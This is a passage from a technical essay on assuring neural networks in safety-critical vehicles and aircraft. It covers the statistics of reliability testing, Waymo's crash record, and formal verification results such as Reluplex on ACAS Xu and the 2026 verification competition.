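These calculations depend on somebody having listed the right conditions. EASA itself says that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. Two photographs in the same box can differ in countless ways that aren't on the list, and an overturned lorry or an escaped horse may not be in any box. The developer can ask experts to review the list, as EASA recommends, but the experts can only add conditions they think of.

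### Licensing people without a specification

It may seem unfair to demand a specification for a network when people can qualify to drive without one. Nobody gives a learner driver a definition of "pedestrian". In many countries, a candidate shows that they can see well enough, answers questions about the rules of the road, and drives with an examiner for less than an hour.

The driving test can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. Salay and Czarnecki observe that all humans are experts on recognising pedestrians. An examiner who has seen a candidate stop for a man in a grey coat doesn't need to repeat the test with a blue coat or on a slightly darker afternoon. The Nvidia network went wrong on an image that was only slightly darker. Human drivers also tend to fail in familiar ways, when they are tired, drunk or distracted, and there are laws about all of these. If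 one driver has an unusual weakness, the next driver probably doesn't share it, whereas a manufacturer may install the same network in a hundred thousand cars.

This is a good reply, but it shows only that a network needs more evidence than a learner driver, not that the evidence has to include a full specification. After enough experience with one kind of network, engineers might learn which changes are harmless, much as examiners have with people. A developer can also give a network far more driving tests than any person would sit through. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a function where matching a careful human would be good enough, but weaker for the most critical aircraft functions, because no licensing authority tries to show that a pilot will make fewer than one fatal mistake in a billion hours.

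### Deriving a network from requirements

The first premise is that developers currently select networks by score. For pedestrian detection and similar tasks, even more careful developers probably could not derive a network from requirements instead, because there are no complete, detailed requirements to derive it from. The premise may be just as true for the infusion pump, but it matters less because the developer can check the selected network against a rule that covers every input, in some cases with a mathematical proof.

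Even for perception, developers can write requirements for the whole vehicle or aircraft, including how often it may fail and in which conditions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* gives examples of how to formulate requirements for a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway, at aviation's strictest assurance level. A requirement such as "miss no more than one runway in ten million approaches" gives testers a target failure rate, though it doesn't help anyone choose the network's weights.

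## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a runway detector may miss no more than one runway in ten million approaches, and a developer runs ten million simulated approaches without a miss. A detector that misses one runway in ten million on average would have a 37% chance of passing this test, and a slightly worse one would have nearly the same chance, so passing is weak evidence that the detector meets the limit. To reduce the 37% chance to 5%, the developer needs to run about 30 million approaches without a miss.

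### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The developer looks for the rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 3 per 1,000 hours. The aviation targets require far longer tests.

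| Worst effect of failure | Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain that "95% confidence" here means that a failure-free run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing.

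One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. The developer will want to fix the fault, but the fixed version will then have no test hours.

The rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, that the trials are independent, so one success doesn't make the next more likely, and that test conditions match those in service. A network that fails only in fog, once per 100 hours of it, will fail about once per 10,000 hours in a city that has fog 1% of the time, but once per 1,000 hours where there is fog 10% of the time. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore include a description of the expected use, called an operational profile, in their method for estimating how often a learned component will be wrong. They knew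 of only two earlier studies of testing for learned components that explicitly did this.

### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for the first failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

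Some engineers hoped to shorten the testing with reliability growth models, which plot how the failure rate drops as developers fix faults and then extend the curve. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and waiting for the 23rd to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

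They found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers can't shorten its testing in this way.

Another popular idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs had already found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce. Developers also cannot establish independence by testing. If shared failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, even though the system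 would fail a hundred times more often than a target of one failure in a billion hours allows.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. An observer with no initial opinion, who then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another s clean hours at

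t / (t + s).

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it a 99% chance of running another ten hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. To give it a 50% chance of running another billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion without one.

Their paper also explains why fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In one command and control system, testing had run for 22 times the average time between failures when that average reached 289 time units, and for 70 times the average when it reached 1,054. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault of any size, so confidence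 in the repaired program requires another long run without failures.

A developer's good record is a limited substitute for test hours. If a method has produced an adequate system n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a good record and a clean test together are better than either alone, but they thought the combination would still fall far short of what is needed.

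In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their earlier message still held, and complained that people cited them for fixed numerical limits they had never set. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but such tests leave doubt about the simulator and about the program that decides whether each answer was right. If there is a 1% chance that this program can't recognise a certain kind of failure, another billion hours without a detected failure won't reduce that chance. This is a serious problem for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write down the right answer for every image.

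### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A car's developer usually has some reason to believe the car is safe before the road tests, such as a simple, conventionally verified subsystem that can bring it to a safe stop. The rule of three does not account for this prior evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can, but it requires the assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify so much detail, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the result may depend mainly on details the assessor invented.

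Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this figure", and the method finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to a calculation that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had published in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car needs

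ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years.

Now suppose the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% of the belief sits at a rate only just worse than the human one, since a car like that is the hardest unacceptable car to catch by testing. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. Each clean mile favours the safe car very slightly, in proportion to the difference between the two rates, about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. The distance needed is

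ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

An assessor who starts only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. So the method can require much less driving than the rule of three or much more, depending on the strength of the earlier evidence. It also never supports a claim stricter than the one the assessor started with. The result for an assessor who starts 90% sure depends heavily on that initial confidence, which needs supporting evidence if the car relies on a neural network.

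Deaths during testing greatly increase the number of miles required. Zhao, Salako and colleagues considered how many miles would support a claim that a car is 20% safer than human drivers if testing had caused 43 deaths. RAND's approach requires about 5 billion miles, but conservative Bayesian inference with the same 90% belief requires 79 billion.

### When tests resemble one another

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, but a detector that recognises a pedestrian in one picture will almost certainly recognise the same pedestrian a thirtieth of a second later. If successes and failures come in runs of about 1,000 pictures, a million pictures provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million.

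Assessors rarely know how strongly their tests are related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out the consequences of an assessor's slight doubt about independence. Its example is a nuclear protection system that is allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. In the extreme case of dependence, every test has the same outcome as the first. A system slightly worse than the target would then have about a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether there are ten or ten million.

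At first, an assessor who gives such dependence a 5% chance gains confidence from clean tests almost as fast as one who assumes independence. As the clean tests continue, that confidence peaks and then falls towards zero. This happens because a system with a small but real failure rate should eventually fail in independent tests. When it never does, the assessor increasingly suspects that the tests were all alike, or too easy, or that the checking program was missing the failures.

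This is the most pessimistic reading that the assessor's beliefs allow. Preliminary results suggest the problem is much smaller if the assessor thinks there is some chance that the software has no faults. That is a reasonable hope for a short program, but it is hard to defend for a pedestrian detector, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. Salako and Zhao extended the analysis to self-driving cars in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). They concluded that testing is futile if the assessor begins with too little confidence, and that in some cases a few failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would.

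### Waymo's record

Self-driving cars have an easier target than aircraft, because they can be an improvement if they crash less often than human drivers do. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In its latest analysis, which covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

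These figures imply roughly 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Data through March 2026, also from Waymo, showed 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about 50 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the newsletter Understanding AI reports 159 expected for human drivers and 34 actual for Waymo over Waymo's first 96 million miles. The intervals below come from a simple calculation using these counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count.

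| Outcome | Data through | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | June 2026 | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployed | June 2025 | 159 | 34 | 79% | 70–85% |
| Serious injury or death | March 2026 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so any serious objection has to be about the comparison. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Loupia (2026) advises caution about the method in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Outsiders can check part of the comparison because the files that Waymo (2025) released list individual crashes with their federal report numbers. The human benchmark for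 injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also favours Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The advantage may vary by place, as Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results don't extend to snowy country roads.

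The record settles the question for injuries of any kind in these cities, and probably for serious injuries too, although three crashes are a small basis for an exact percentage. It doesn't settle the question for deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are no worse. There has been at least one death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was hardly to blame, but a count that ignores fault has to include the crash. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The right human rate for these streets may also differ from the national one.

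Waymo could reach such distances within a few years, so testing could show whether its cars meet the human standard even for deaths. Testing against the aviation standard would take far more driving. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. If the cars had never had a particular kind of failure in that time, the rule of three would show only that its rate was below about 1 in 4.5 million hours. That upper bound is more than 200 times the limit for a catastrophic failure on an aircraft.

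### Miles driven on old software

Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready. A new version has no miles of its own when it is released, so Waymo could hardly use that version's crash data to make the decision. Waymo was already updating its software during the early road tests that Zhao, Robu and colleagues analysed, so its total combines the records of many versions.

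Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record can support claims about a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim with the strong prior belief described above. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe as A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

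The last figure is higher than the one for A with no record because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about B. The assessor initially had a 90% belief that A was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has only an 80% belief that B is no worse than A. The other 20% allows B to be worse than a human driver, however well A drove. Adding more miles on A eventually increases the testing B needs, since a nearly perfect A would be hard for B to match. If the assessor had separate evidence about B as good as the original evidence about A, it would make sense to use that as well.

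A developer therefore needs strong evidence that an update did no harm. A reviewer can often see which functions a one-line change to conventional code affects, but retraining may change every weight in a network. Even a new random seed can change how a network handles unusual images, as happened with the copies of ResNet-50. A developer can replay old recordings through the new network, including those of every past crash. This works well for finding old faults that have returned, but less well for finding new ones, which may appear in situations the old network handled so easily that nobody kept the recordings.

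### How airliners became reliable

Airliners are safer than any test could have shown in advance. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that the industry learned to make airliners reliable mostly by flying them. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a new airliner shares much of its structure and many of its systems with types that have already flown for millions of hours. Investigators study accidents, and engineers correct the causes throughout the fleet. Downer argues that the tests and calculations done before approval deserve less credit than they usually get, and that regulators can trust a new design mainly because it resembles old ones they know well.

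Littlewood and Strigini had described the same route in 1993. A series of small improvements, each kept in service long enough to build a convincing record, could in principle raise reliability from ordinary to extreme levels. They also warned that a small change can have large effects. Strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to a part that can't bear it, and in some old, large programs a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. The Boeing 737 MAX came from a family of aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, but a flight control function added to it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

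If Downer is right, a network that its developer retrains every few weeks can't earn trust the way airliners did. The developer can learn from accidents, and may do so faster than aviation ever has, but the network isn't stable enough for experience to accumulate. A developer could freeze a network for years and allow only small, well-understood changes, but known faults would then stay in place longer. Airliners also began with decades of crashes that passengers accepted at the time, and few regulators would knowingly approve a new technology on those terms today.

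### A statistical certificate for black boxes

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a quicker way to certify networks without looking inside them. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions that the certificate covers. The developer then uses a method called RoMA to check whether the network meets the limit. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these confidence values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA fits a normal curve to them and uses it to estimate how often such alterations would make the network misclassify the image. A related tool averages the estimates over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

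Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's automatic emergency braking system. They divide a limit of one failure per billion hours among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They present the example as a proof of concept, and nobody has certified a real system this way. In an earlier check on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

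That check is encouraging for ordinary failure rates, but a rate of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average on a normal curve, far beyond anything a few thousand samples will contain. The result therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the sampled range. If one altered image in a million triggers some unusual fault, a test with 10,000 samples has only a 1% chance of including such an image. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow fault could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

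The margin for sampling error is also a problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. To get the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need

ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images per second, this takes about 73,000 years. Other inequalities require less testing when failures are rare, but the rule of three still applies to whatever the developer observes. The method starts from images that the network already gets right, so it also leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in the unaltered picture.

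The proposal makes more sense for less strict limits. A margin of one in a thousand requires about 2.3 million images, and a developer can run that test overnight and repeat it after every update. It would be useful for an authority to state the acceptable failure rate publicly, whatever method is used to measure it.

### Where tests are enough

The third premise is that tests alone cannot show that a system meets the failure rates required for the most critical functions. It is very well supported for rates near one failure in a billion hours. Faster simulation helps only to the extent that the simulator can be trusted, and a change of version or doubts about independence increase the amount of testing required.

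Testing is more practical for less severe failures. A thousand units can log 300,000 hours in under two weeks, so a developer can realistically test a fixed version against the target for major failures if the conditions are representative. Waymo's record shows that service data can also establish that a system causes common kinds of harm less often than human drivers do.

Other evidence can reduce the testing that critical functions need, but it has to be nearly sufficient by itself. By the same calculation as for the cars, an assessor who is 90% sure before testing that a system is far better than one failure per billion hours still needs about 750 million hours without a failure to become 95% sure. One who starts 94% sure needs about 190 million. For a neural network, this evidence would have to come from proofs, the development process or the design of the surrounding system.

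## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, including those that individual tests miss. The roll-hold network, for example, receives the aircraft's lean and returns the lean to aim for. Testing it at every tenth of a degree from −180 to 180 gives 3,601 results, but the network might still behave unexpectedly between tested angles, such as at 31.74 degrees. Formal verification can settle whether the output stays between −30 and 30 degrees for every angle in the range.

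All such questions have the same form:

for every input x in a set X, does the output f(x) have the property P?

A verification program usually looks for an input in X whose output breaks P. If it finds one, the developer can run this counterexample through the network and see the failure. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved P. On hard questions it may run out of time without reaching an answer. The proof shows only that the network satisfies P, so if the engineer who wrote P forgot to account for leans to the left, the program will prove the wrong property.

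### Bounds and splits

A very small network is enough to show how the proofs work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates each value's range from the ranges of the values it depends on. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim. Both terms depend on the same x, so they can't both be 1, but the method doesn't account for this.

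Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is zero or more, ReLU(−x) is 0, so y equals x and is at most 1. If x is zero or less, ReLU(x) is 0, so y equals −x and is at most 1. The two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds.

Linear bounds can prove the same thing without a split, because they keep x in the formula. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. When the program adds the two bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1.

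Bound propagation carries such bounds through a network layer by layer. Interval bounds take little compute but get much looser with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used interval bounds in parts of two digit-recognition networks. The final bounds changed by about 4 to 6 in the four-layer network and by at least 750 in the six-layer one.

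If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the program splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. It can divide the range of an input, or it can separate the cases where a neuron's ReLU receives a positive value from those where it receives a negative one. It keeps splitting any part that remains unproved. This method, called branch and bound, always gives an answer eventually for a ReLU network and a property made of linear inequalities, but it may take a very long time. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

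In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, one of a large group of problems that most computer scientists believe no program can solve quickly in every case. A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, helps to explain why by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has up to 100 yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Each unknown becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and another rises above 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Proving that the first output can never reach 1 while the second stays at 0 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A program that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly,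 even though 100 unknowns have 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers.

The worst case is not typical, however. Four programs solved all 100 of these puzzles, with an average limit of about 100 seconds each.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified avionics might not have enough memory. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

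Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz's team pointed out that these can't rule out faults between the tested points.

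Their program, Reluplex, looks for a counterexample by repairing inconsistent values. Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives the tiny network above an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5 and sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct. That ReLU now wrongly returns 0.5 for an input of 0, so the program raises its input to 0.5, and x along with it. The other ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly returns 0. All the values are now consistent, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times.

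Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
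| The advice is consistent in a particular region (six properties, one network each) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 41 proofs of the first property took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. The 35 counterexamples to the second property showed acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The property therefore needed correcting, and the failed proofs helped to validate the specification.

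Engineers could write these properties because the inputs are physical quantities. They could define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of the pixels a pedestrian detector receives. The original table also gave the engineers a good idea of what the advice should be. But the ten properties are far from a complete specification. Proving them doesn't show that the networks agree with the table everywhere, or that an aircraft following the advice for a whole encounter will avoid a collision.

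### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verification programs in an annual competition since 2020. Thirteen programs took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Running on a machine with a single graphics processor, it solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

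Verification programs have improved considerably since Reluplex. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark uses the same ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. Three programs solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. These included the instance in the last row of the table above, which Reluplex could not solve.

The winner's results on five benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies.

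| Networks | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

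The networks in the competition ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The winning program solved every instance for the largest network but failed on more than a third of the instances for the vision transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many weights. No program proved anything about the traffic sign classifiers.

One reason is the number of inputs. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a program can cut each range into ten pieces and have only 100,000 boxes to check. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each range in half gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. The program has to split neurons instead, which works well only if the bounds are already fairly tight.

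The property being proved matters just as much. Some of the properties for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, so the values of most of its neurons hardly change. Another benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of its 100 instances and found counterexamples to six. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches during the movement, then lets each pixel vary independently within that range. This allows many images that no camera position would produce, and a counterexample may be one of them.

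The total of 94% is therefore a poor guide to results on a new network. Nearly a third of the instances come from the sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's figure is 91%. Benchmarks entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for them. The vision transformer benchmark excludes instances that a basic method could prove or where a standard attack found a counterexample, so it looks harder. Other benchmarks have become easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that Ladner and colleagues included for comparison, solved 1,551 instances overall, including 149 of the 150 about malware classifiers.

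Some of the benchmarks are close to practical uses. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The programs had to check, for example, that the estimate stays within a given range when the inputs lie within given ranges. Seven programs solved all 62 instances. Another benchmark tests whether a simplified object detector still finds an object after small changes to the image. The winner proved 66 of 72 instances. This resembles pedestrian detection, but each proof covers only small changes to one particular image.

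### The price of provability

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it to keep its bounds tight. They measure the result by comparing standard accuracy with certified accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified images for which a verifier has proved that no change up to a given size would alter the answer.

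The competition report includes a set of CIFAR-10 networks for which the allowed change is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move by up to 8. One of these networks has a standard accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the images correctly. The verifier ran out of time on 1.3% of the images, so for at least 20% of them the network classifies the original image correctly but some allowed change makes it wrong.

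The loss of accuracy is smaller for smaller changes. At 2/255, a network of the same design reaches 83.5% standard and 66.0% certified accuracy. A wider version has higher standard accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%), partly because the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wider network, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

A developer of a safety-critical detector would probably not give up 40 points of accuracy for protection against faint noise. Fog changes an image by far more than 8 steps in 255. Even if a verifier proved the answers for all 10,000 test images, the network could still be wrong on as many as 3 in 10,000 new ones, by the rule of three. Certified accuracy is useful evidence about sensor noise and deliberate tampering, but it is still subject to the limits of testing.

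### Errors in the verifiers

Verification programs have bugs, like other software. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version by a single developer, did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times. The winner did so once, on a benchmark whose makers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

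Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances without a detected error. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which wrote it largely by itself, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Several programs that researchers had developed for years made errors.

A clean record is limited evidence, though, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. They can catch a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. No other program found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It had ten incorrect or unsupported results on other benchmarks, which gives some reason to doubt its 200 proofs. But the competition results don't show whether ACT did much better than its rivals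 or made many mistakes.

A checkable proof would settle this. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, and a proof can be almost as easy to check if the program that finds it records its steps. For the tiny network, the record would list the two halves of the range and the bounds for each. A short, separate program could confirm the arithmetic without relying on the program that found the split. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require such records in the competition.

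George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, built a system in which outside programs can propose bounds and Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, verifies them. The user then has to trust Lean's small core instead of a large and fast-changing verifier. Developers usually export a network to another file format before they verify it, and the exported version may treat the edges of an image differently or leave out a step that prepares the data, in which case the proof doesn't apply to the network in use. To address this risk, TorchLean uses one definition of the network for both running and checking it, but the fast code for graphics processors remains outside the proof.

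### Exact numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never gives a smaller result for a larger input. In the common 32-bit format, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but for an input about three millionths higher the computer returns roughly 0.93749994. A verifier using exact arithmetic could correctly prove that the function never decreases, but the program in the aircraft would still return a smaller result for some slightly larger inputs.

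Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In the 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format can't represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. A different chip or software library may add a network's values in a different order and get a slightly different output. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that such differences can be large enough to invalidate many proofs.

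They then tested whether general software verifiers, which do reason about rounding, could check the network's code directly. They ran eight verifiers on 912 cases with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers were right in 11% of cases, wrong in 3%, and gave no verdict in the rest. The verifiers generally couldn't handle more than one layer at a time reliably.

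For a small network, a simpler way to deal with rounding is to leave a margin. If the developer can show that rounding changes the roll-hold network's output by at most 0.01 degrees, then proving a limit of 29.99 degrees with exact numbers is enough. This is harder for a classifier, where a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can change the answer. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results, so even the ACAS Xu proofs had a small gap.

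### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because they multiply values that depend on the same input. Interval bounds on these products are loose because they ignore that dependence. If x lies between −1 and 1, x times x lies between 0 and 1, but treating the two factors as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1. A transformer contains many such products, and the errors in their bounds accumulate.

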